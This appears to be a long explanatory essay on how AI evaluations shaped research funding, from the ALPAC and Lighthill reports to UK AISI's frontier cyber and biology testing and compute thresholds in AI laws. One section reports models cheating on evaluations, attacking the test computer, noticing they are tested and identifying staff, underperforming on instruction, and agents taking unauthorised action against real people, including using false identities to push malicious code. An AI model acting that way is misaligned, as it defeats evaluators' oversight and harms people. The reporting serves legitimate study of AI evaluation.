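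In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that goes back to secret tests. Organisations with unreleased data can submit it along with a task, and developers can submit models for NIST to test on it (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and use models that can interpret images. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that includes the uncertainty of each score, which leaderboards usually leave out. The programme started with results from a single model, but NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

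In the new programme, NIST keeps the test data and runs the tests itself. This addresses a problem Pallett noticed in 1987, when repeated use of the test recordings was turning them into training material. His Bureau had to send the recordings to the competitors, who ran the tests themselves. The new arrangement still loses some of its protection over time, because a developer who submits one version after another can learn from the scores which changes help.

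The programme does less to stop research from narrowing. Taking part is voluntary, and NIST plans to publish scores but not how the models work, so competitors will learn less from each other than DARPA's contractors did. Godfrey's gap also remains. NIST's *FAQs* warn that models shouldn't be expected to do equally well on new data and tasks, though some generalisation may be possible once there are many more tests. A fire service that wants to know whether a model can interpret the service's videos will still need a test that uses them, and could get one by offering the videos to NIST.

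## Budget records and archives: did poor evaluations cause the cutbacks?

In the usual story, a damning report makes funders lose confidence and an AI winter follows. Writers tell this story about ALPAC's 1966 report on machine translation and Lighthill's 1973 survey, but the phrase "AI winter" is more recent than both. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University imagined a disaster in which DARPA's vehicles failed to drive, start-ups went bust and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts this in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). People applied the phrase to the 1970s only later.

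If a report caused a cut, funding should fall only after the report appears, and by more than in similar fields that nobody had criticised. Officials should also mention the report when they explain their decision. But all of this could also be true if officials commissioned the report to justify a cut they had already chosen. It therefore matters what funders were thinking before they asked for the evaluation, and whether they would have made the cut anyway.

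### Translation budgets before and after ALPAC

The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to the ALPAC report, lists the grants behind the report's $20 million total. The table adds up the grants by US fiscal year, which then ran from July to June. It leaves out money that one agency passed through another.

| Fiscal year | Defense Department ($ million) | CIA ($ million) | National Science Foundation ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
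|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 1962 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1963 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1964 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 1965 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Spending fell by more than 60% in fiscal 1965, which ended 17 months before ALPAC published its report. The drop is partly due to timing, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears against the usual story that the report caused the cutbacks. The National Science Foundation made about three-quarters of its 1964 grants, by value, in June, the last month of the fiscal year, so the researchers would have spent most of that money in 1965. The Air Force opened its translation service in February 1964, which may explain why its spending more than tripled that year and then dropped back. Total spending averaged $2.8 million a year over fiscal 1964 and 1965, more than in any of the previous three years.

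Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their funding for four or five years. The Air Force and the CIA did cut theirs. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, and the CIA's last payment to Georgetown University covered the period up to March 1963. But the National Science Foundation raised its spending every year from 1961 to 1964, so total support did not shrink.

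Several projects also ended before the committee could have affected them. Hutchins lists those at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964, and says that Georgetown had no funding after 1963. Harvard still had money, however, because the National Science Foundation gave it $240,500 in June 1964, the foundation's largest grant to the university. Anthony Oettinger, the Harvard researcher who sat on ALPAC, had lost faith in machine translation, so the Harvard group may have given up on it before its sponsor did.

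The appendix stops in 1965, so it can't show what happened to budgets after the report, but the projects' later history gives a rough idea. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, so the research took years to wind down. When the Texas project restarted in 1978, Siemens, a German company, funded it.

Hutchins blames ALPAC for ending substantial American funding for about twenty years, and he is probably right that the report made the cutback last so long. Before 1966, researchers who lost one sponsor might find another, since the National Science Foundation was spending more while the CIA withdrew. ALPAC then gave the same unfavourable advice to the Foundation, the CIA and the Defense Department at once. According to Hutchins, interest in machine translation became almost shameful, and in 1984 a conference held a panel on when to expect the next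 ALPAC report.

Funding for machine translation did not recover, despite evidence that the technology was useful. An official at Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Nelson that 16 to 20 scientists there regularly used unedited machine translations. They liked getting them quickly, and the laboratory planned to use more. But neither Hutchins nor Nelson quotes an official who refused a grant because of ALPAC. The argument that the report caused the cutbacks depends on their timing and on the fact that the agencies had asked for advice.

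### Trouble at Edinburgh

The Edinburgh group was breaking up before Lighthill began his survey. Its founders had never agreed on what AI was for. Donald Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, while Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory wanted to use computers to understand the mind. They also competed for computer equipment, according to the Royal Society. Gregory, who had done much of the administration, left for Bristol in 1970, and the university reorganised the department as a school of separate groups under a steering committee. Brian Flowers of the Science Research Council first wrote to Lighthill in September 1971, according to letters Agar cites.

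Accounts differ on why the Council wanted a review. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, says the Council had heard about the discord. He took over Gregory's group and later ran the whole department, so he knew the quarrel first-hand. The Royal Society emphasises disappointing results and the price of American computers. Haigh says the Council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar's finding that the Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer fits Haigh's explanation but doesn't prove it.

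After the report, the university held its own review, and in 1974 the review committee recommended keeping AI research but closing the school. Most of the remaining groups merged into one Department of Artificial Intelligence, Michie got a separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex.

A good deal of research continued after the Lighthill report. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) dates Freddy II, a robot that assembled toy models from a heap of parts, to 1973–76. Lighthill had been especially critical of robots, but work on this one went on for about three years after his report. Others at Edinburgh worked on automated reasoning and on teaching children with computers. David Warren, who later reviewed Japan's Fifth Generation project, helped turn the logic programming language Prolog into a practical tool.

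By 1979 the department had only four academic staff. This figure somewhat exaggerates the damage, because two senior researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved that year to the university's computer science department. But the AI department was still very small for what had been one of the world's few centres of research in the field.

According to the Royal Society, funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly" because of the report. Howe describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics that lasted a decade. Neither gives any amounts, which makes it hard to compare AI with other subjects. Alonso notes in a history of AISB, the British society for AI researchers, that it became an independent learned society in 1974. This suggests that interest had not collapsed, although members can keep a society going without research grants.

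Edinburgh would probably have had to reorganise without Lighthill, because its leaders couldn't work together. But a feud at one university was no reason to doubt the whole subject, so the wider loss of confidence is harder to explain without him. In 1982 Roger Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill, and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The government launched the Alvey programme in 1983 in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, and the Edinburgh department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15. The Japanese project had drawn heavily on Edinburgh's version of Prolog, so work done there during the cutbacks helped bring about the recovery.

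### Congress, budget lines and new directors

American researchers were under pressure to show military relevance more than three years before Lighthill's 1973 report. The Mansfield Amendment, which tied military research to military uses, became law on 19 November 1969 as part of the bill authorising defence spending. Many Americans had come to think during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over university science. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Defense Department's support for some basic research fell quickly, and several of its computer science programmes moved to the National Science Foundation. Haigh dates the law restricting ARPA to 1973, but the Council cites the 1969 statute itself.

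AI had its own budget line at ARPA from 1969, which made it an easier target for cuts. Some members of Congress also objected to research on games such as chess.

The National Research Council says that Lighthill's report led the Defense Department to set up a panel on ARPA's AI programme, and that the panel included some of the field's leading researchers and raised some of the same questions. The panel's findings went to George Heilmeier, a senior defence research official who soon became DARPA's director. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. The sociologist James Fleck concluded that Lighthill's report had sharpened the focus of American AI research, but Saul Amarel, a leading AI researcher, said that "it didn't affect this country".

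Fleck and Amarel may both be partly right, because a funder can move money from one kind of AI to another without cutting the total. Peter Hart, for example, had worked on SRI's robot. After its funding ended, he became known for his work on expert systems, which became the most fashionable branch of AI in the 1980s. Lighthill was also pushing in the same direction as Congress. By 1973 DARPA already had a legal reason to prefer work with a clear military use, and it might well have cut robotics without him.

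The speech programme is a clearer case of a cut that the evaluation did not start, since its manager had warned of a money shortage ten months before the tests. He gave the warning during Heilmeier's first year as director, so the change of director and the demand for relevance could both have contributed, and the timing doesn't show which of them did.

### Was there a first AI winter?

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023), Haigh argues that the supposed winter of 1974–80 never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, or one in eleven ACM members. Membership grew by about 23% a year in the five years after Lighthill's report, faster than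 before.

Haigh also points out that nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977 and American researchers founded their own national association in 1979. Without a count of research papers, he used Google's Ngram viewer to track the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a large collection of English books. Its use stalled in the mid-1960s, a supposed golden age, and rose steadily through the 1970s. He suspects that the story of a winter came from a few famous laboratories, whose researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

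These measures have weaknesses. Several books attacking AI appeared in those years, and they add to the word count as much as books praising it. Computer science was also expanding. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. SIGART grew at a similar rate from 1969 to 1978, so much of its growth may just reflect the number of new computer scientists. But this can't explain why SIGART grew so much faster than the ACM as a whole, which grew by less than 50% over the same nine years.

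The best reply to Haigh is that interest and funding can move in opposite directions. Haigh himself emphasises that AI researchers needed expensive computers and had few sponsors. One agency's decision could therefore do great damage. The thousand new members who joined SIGART did not replace the robotics funding that SRI lost. Haigh accepts that researchers at the elite laboratories may have suffered, but he has no yearly budget figures for the 1970s to show how much.

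The National Research Council found that funding for the elite laboratories at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. This supports Haigh's argument, because these laboratories depended most on DARPA and would have been the most likely in America to go through a funding winter. The cuts of the 1970s hit particular places and subjects, such as robotics at SRI, speech recognition after 1976 and much of British AI, while American AI as a whole kept growing.

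### How long was the speech and translation gap?

Liberman describes a gap in American research funding from 1975 to 1986 for both speech recognition and machine translation. Programme dates show a shorter gap for speech and a longer one for translation.

According to Language Industry Monitor, DARPA stopped its large-scale funding of speech research from 1976 to 1984. During that gap, Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research did persuade Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1979, to pay for a study of what the old programme had achieved.

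The Texas translation project ended in 1975, which does match the start of Liberman's gap. But DARPA did not start another translation programme until about 1991, when it gave a contract to the speech company Dragon Systems, so the gap lasted about sixteen years. One possible explanation is that ALPAC had questioned whether machine translation was needed at all, while critics of the 1976 tests had only questioned whether one speech programme had met its targets.

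### The late 1980s

Haigh thinks the AI winter that began in the late 1980s was real. But federal budgets had not collapsed by 1988, the last year in the National Research Council's figures.

| Federal spending on AI research ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research, DARPA | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Basic research, civilian agencies | 12 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |
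| All AI research, including Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

DARPA cut basic AI research by 18% in 1988, but civilian agencies added almost exactly the same amount, and total federal spending rose by 7%. These figures mostly predate Jack Schwartz's cuts, since he arrived at DARPA after fiscal 1988 had begun. The budget that included DARPA's basic AI research later shrank from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

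Much of the bust took place in industry, without any government evaluation. Companies had bought expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, until general-purpose workstations became good enough to replace them. Expert systems also needed constant upkeep. In 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few companies could afford that. Haigh also mentions budget cuts under President Reagan. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump depended on local budgets and markets as well as the technology.

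The table judges each evaluation by whether the cut would probably have happened without it.

| Cut | What had happened before the evaluation | Other likely causes | Role of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation after ALPAC, 1966 | The CIA had withdrawn and the Air Force had cut back from its 1959 peak, but the National Science Foundation was spending more | Researchers' own disappointment | **Cause** of how long and how widely funding stayed low, but not of the first cuts |
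| British AI after Lighthill, 1973 | The Edinburgh group was splitting up | Feuding and the price of computers | **Justification** for changes at Edinburgh; probably a **cause** of the wider loss of confidence |
| DARPA speech research, 1976 | The programme's manager had warned that money was short | Demands for military relevance, a new director and the lack of a useful device | **Neither** at first; the dispute over the tests may have served as a **justification** later |
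| DARPA's AI cuts from 1987 | The self-driving vehicle had passed its formal demonstrations | Federal budget cuts and a shift to parallel computing | **Neither** for the demonstrations; Schwartz's own judgement of the field was a **cause** |

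## Government tests of frontier AI models since 2023

DARPA paid for Harpy and the Autonomous Land Vehicle, so it could set their tests in advance and end their funding afterwards. Governments have much less control over today's frontier models, because companies build them with private money. Officials test these models mainly for security risks, because a model that is good at programming or biology might also help someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon.

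The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, has tested models since November 2023. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30. Developers work with it voluntarily and often let it test models before release.

Governments that test models for security risks now have to worry about scores that are too low. DARPA had to watch for tests that exaggerated performance, because its contractors wanted high scores. If a security evaluator underrates a model because the test was too short or the tools were poor, ministers will think they have more time to prepare than they do. AISI therefore tries to find out the most a model can do, often with the developer's safeguards against misuse switched off. The public version of the same model may refuse to help with the same tasks. This kind of test is called a capability evaluation because it measures what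 a model can do rather than what it tends to do in use.

### Questions, laboratory instructions and hacking tasks

AISI's simplest tests are sets of questions. It has more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and as many in chemistry, on topics such as how to design an experiment, and it keeps them private. People with PhDs or similar experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. These baselines help readers interpret a model's score, as the human driver in a pickup truck did for DARPA's desert trials. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first beat the biologists in early 2024. By 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than the biologists, or roughly 61% of the marks.

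Someone who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out. AISI therefore also asks models to write laboratory instructions, which AI graders mark from 1 to 10. A mark below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. To check the marks, AISI had some of the instructions tried in a laboratory.

It also tested how much models help people. Non-experts who used a model to write instructions for a virus experiment had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version, compared with people with only the internet. Odds are easy to confuse with probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the model group did.

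AISI tests models' hacking ability with 96 short tasks, which it calls its narrow cyber suite. In each one, the model has to find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in software. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a technical person who knows little about security to tasks for an expert with ten years' experience.

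AISI's largest tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The Last Ones, for example, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. A range tests whether a model can carry out a long plan and recover from its mistakes, which short tasks hardly measure. But AISI deliberately built a way in to The Last Ones, and nobody defends the network. DARPA's organisers similarly made their test easier by choosing desert routes without small rocks.

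### How much a model may spend

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full ability, using tools, prompts and computing budget. The evaluator usually connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. The evaluator also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model can process before the test stops. Tokens are short pieces of text, typically a word or part of one.

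Until late 2025, a bigger token budget rarely made much difference, because models got stuck early. AISI and the security company Irregular then tested newer models with much larger budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These long runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a criminal could easily afford them.

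Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds between five and six percentage points. The next five or six points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. An evaluator with limited money may have to stop while the score is still rising.

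Small token budgets are particularly misleading on long tasks. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model that fails with 10 million may lack the ability, or it may just have run out of tokens, and the score is the same either way.

### From eight months to 4.7

AISI's best-known estimate of progress uses time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes the method for the narrow cyber suite:

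1. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task. It has timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' guesses for the rest.
2. It runs each model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. It uses the results to estimate how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. It finds the length at which the chance of success is 80%.
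5. It compares the best models of each period to see how quickly this length has doubled.

AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model might take more or less time.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it calculated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason step by step before answering. The table compares the two rates, starting from a time horizon of 16 minutes.

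| Time from the start | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 1 year | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| 2 years | 2 hours 8 minutes | 9 hours 11 minutes |

After a year, the faster rate gives a time horizon about twice as long as the slower one, and after two years more than four times as long. Someone planning a country's cyber defences would therefore want to know which rate is right.

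The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. AISI described the eight-month figure as an upper bound when it published it in December 2025, so it already thought progress might be faster. The chart published with it also went back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate covers only the period since late 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration between November and February therefore probably comes from leaving out the slower early years.

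To check whether a single model was responsible for the new estimate, AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, using results from METR, the research non-profit that developed the method. Software engineering overlaps with hacking, so the two estimates are not fully independent, but they are close even though METR used different tasks.

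Then two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either rate predicted. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It had used a handful of models to estimate a changing rate, and its best estimate had held for about three months.

### When the tasks became too easy

The new models were also hard to measure because of a ceiling effect. When systems score near the top of a test, their scores no longer show how capable they are.

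Only six tasks in the suite took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. To calculate a time horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough to bring the success rate down to 80%. If a model never fails, AISI can't tell whether its horizon is 15 hours or 150.

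Six tasks are also too few to establish that a model is reliable. A model that can solve 80% of all possible eight-hour tasks would have a 26% chance (0.8^6) of being able to solve all six in a random selection. The results for Mythos Preview are strong evidence that it can do long tasks, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about what share of them it can do.

AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because, without a limit, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their horizons. The limit also let AISI compare new models fairly with old ones. But AISI knew that the limit understated the latest models' abilities, because they gained the most from extra tokens.

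In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed how much the token limit mattered. Using a statistical method that restrains extreme estimates, AISI estimated that the best models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If the doubling time at the lower budget was still 4.7 months, it would be just under three months at the higher one.

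The 14-hour estimate is especially uncertain because the longest task in May took 12 hours. Unless AISI had added longer ones by July, no model had attempted a 14-hour task. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The steeper trend still makes sense, since the low budget had been cutting off the long tasks where newer models improved most.

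AISI now reports results at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which further increases don't help a model solve harder tasks. METR (2026) similarly argues that scores need to account for spending when spending more helps a lot, and that many tests designed around human abilities stop being useful as models get very good. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

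### Zero Energy

One response to a ceiling effect is to write a harder test, as NIST did in the 1990s when it moved from sentences about ships to telephone conversations. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much more secure network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

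AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the range the first time the institute used it. The table uses figures from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
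| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both got perfect scores, so the test can't rank them by success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed little more than a third as much time and money. Both models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before.

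The result surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last a lot longer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Some newspapers reported that the model had done in five hours what took people five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months were spent building the test, while the five hours were spent passing it. The five-hour run was also the fastest of the twelve. AISI's published comparisons don't include human attackers trying the range under the same conditions, so the result has no published human baseline like those for the biology questions.

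AISI had also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more access at the start than it intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. The range had no security team to detect them, no cloud systems and no real users. AISI plans to give the next version separate starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

The lack of defenders is probably the test's biggest limitation as a guide to a real company's security. An intruder may be able to ignore alarms for 15 hours in a simulation, but a good security team might stop the attack in the first hour. The test does show that the models can find and use weaknesses that nobody planted. AISI judged that the results supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating, which brings extra safeguards.

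### How quickly the abilities spread

Developers cannot enforce safeguards on an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, remove the safeguards and run it privately. AISI therefore also measures how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare.

In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most models it tested in 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks, but on the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5 from the previous November. This comparison didn't cover the sudden improvement in April, so the next gap may be longer.

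The British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 weaknesses in browser software, the best American models managed to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

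Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, which the average score doesn't show. Attackers can often try again, so the best attempt may matter more than the average one. If the model's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The American institute and its unpublished rules

The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, which launched its own programme of secret tests in July 2026.

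In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together. By the end of the year they had published joint tests of two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to AISI's list of its work. Several of the American institute's later public reports have been about Chinese models. CAISI found, for example, that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but was behind the leading American ones. Such findings are more useful for comparing countries than for judging how dangerous the leading American models are.

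Comparisons like these depend on statistics that combine many tests. On the scale in the Kimi K3 report, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower model solves half of a set of tasks, the higher one should solve about 91%. Kimi K3's position on that scale came from the browser test alone, so the institutes gave it a wider margin of error than the other models.

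The American institute has also begun to make tests with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with both harmless and harmful work. Scale AI, which developed it, tested about 30 models. They got around half of the questions right on average, and the best got 67%. Models often answered even after identifying a possible harmful use. Scale has a commercial interest in such tests because it hopes to build similar ones for other parts of government, but it kept the questions from model developers.

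There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but those reasons apply much less to the rules for testing. AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, and a model that has trained on the questions will get a misleading score. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models but didn't publish it. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

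Some of the framework may be sensitive, since attackers would like to know what the government looks for. But without the rules, the public can't tell what passing means. AISI's estimate for the best models rose from 2 hours to 14 only because it allowed them more tokens. A government that tested at the lower budget could truthfully report a reassuring result that it would not have found at the higher one.

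### Models that cheat, notice the test or leave it

Token limits cause tests to understate what models can do, but cheating can inflate their scores. AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's staff read the records of test runs before publishing scores, and they believe they caught all successful cheating. This review takes time and will become less reliable as models get better at hiding what they did.

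A model may also realise that it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs of this. In April 2026 an AI agent in an isolated AISI test environment worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff, despite precautions. Test awareness is most worrying when testing how a model tends to behave, because the model might behave better when it thinks it is being watched. It would make a capability score too low only if the model also chose to do badly. In 2025 AISI found that models could do this when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so on their own.

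Some tests have affected real systems and people. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. AISI deliberately gave its test agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs in July, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent created false identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

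AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). The Zero Energy test ran without internet access, which made it safer but a little less realistic, because a real attacker could download new tools.

### Why publish an uncertain estimate?

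AISI acknowledges several weaknesses in its time horizons. Human time is a rough guide to difficulty, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily do others that people find hard. Very few people have attempted the longest tasks under timed conditions. The short tasks cover only some of the skills an attacker needs. A steady doubling is a convenient description of past results, and AISI says its trends are not forecasts.

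Readers tend to remember the number and forget such warnings. A figure like 4.7 months sounds much more precise than it is, and it was already out of date when AISI published it. AISI also has conflicting incentives. Alarming results make its work seem more important, but it has reason to stay on good terms with developers because it needs access to their new models. It's hard to tell from outside which incentive is stronger.

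Even so, AISI was right to publish. Its estimates of the speed of progress differ, but all of them, like METR's results from other tasks, show time horizons doubling in months. A hospital deciding whether to replace its old software this year or in five years would make the same choice whether the doubling time was four months or eight. AISI also knows that its token limit makes its time horizons too low, and readers can allow for an error much more easily when they know its direction.

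AISI repeated its tests and found within months that its first estimate of the pace of progress was too slow, and that its token limit had led it to underestimate progress. The machine translation committee measured quality only once, in the 1960s, so it could not see a trend. AISI also published its method along with its results, so outsiders can follow each correction and take it into account when they judge the next estimate.

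On the day the Zero Energy results came out, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), which warned that advances in frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation. The evidence came from a single simulated network with a setup error and no defenders. The NCSC issued the warning without waiting for a better version. The last range took five months to build, and the models that a better one was meant to measure will probably be out of date by the time it is ready.

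## Thresholds in AI safety frameworks and laws

A high score in one of AISI's tests doesn't oblige anyone to act. Some governments and companies have tried to decide in advance what should happen by setting threshold rules, under which a duty begins when a measured quantity passes a stated level.

Tax authorities have long used thresholds. In 2025, a British business had to register for value-added tax once its yearly turnover passed £90,000. The rule is easy to apply, but economists have found unusually many businesses with turnover just below the threshold. AI safety frameworks and laws set thresholds for either the computation used to train a model or what the model can do.

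### Lines at 10^25 and 10^26

Computation thresholds are measured in arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The American thresholds are ten times as high.

| Rule | Line (operations) | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Applied since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
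| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force since 1 January 2026, with some provisions later |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | Signed, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 | Tell the government about training plans and safety tests | Rescinded in January 2025 |

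Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed some other duties, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

New York lawmakers originally used spending on computing to determine which developers the law would cover. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes an agreement to use $500 million in revenue instead, and California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers of that size. The governor signed the New York amendments in March 2026. They give the state's financial regulator broad power to write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*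 (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress may override the state laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, and would give the federal government power to block a model's release (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

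### A model just under the European line

Developers can estimate training computation with a short formula:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

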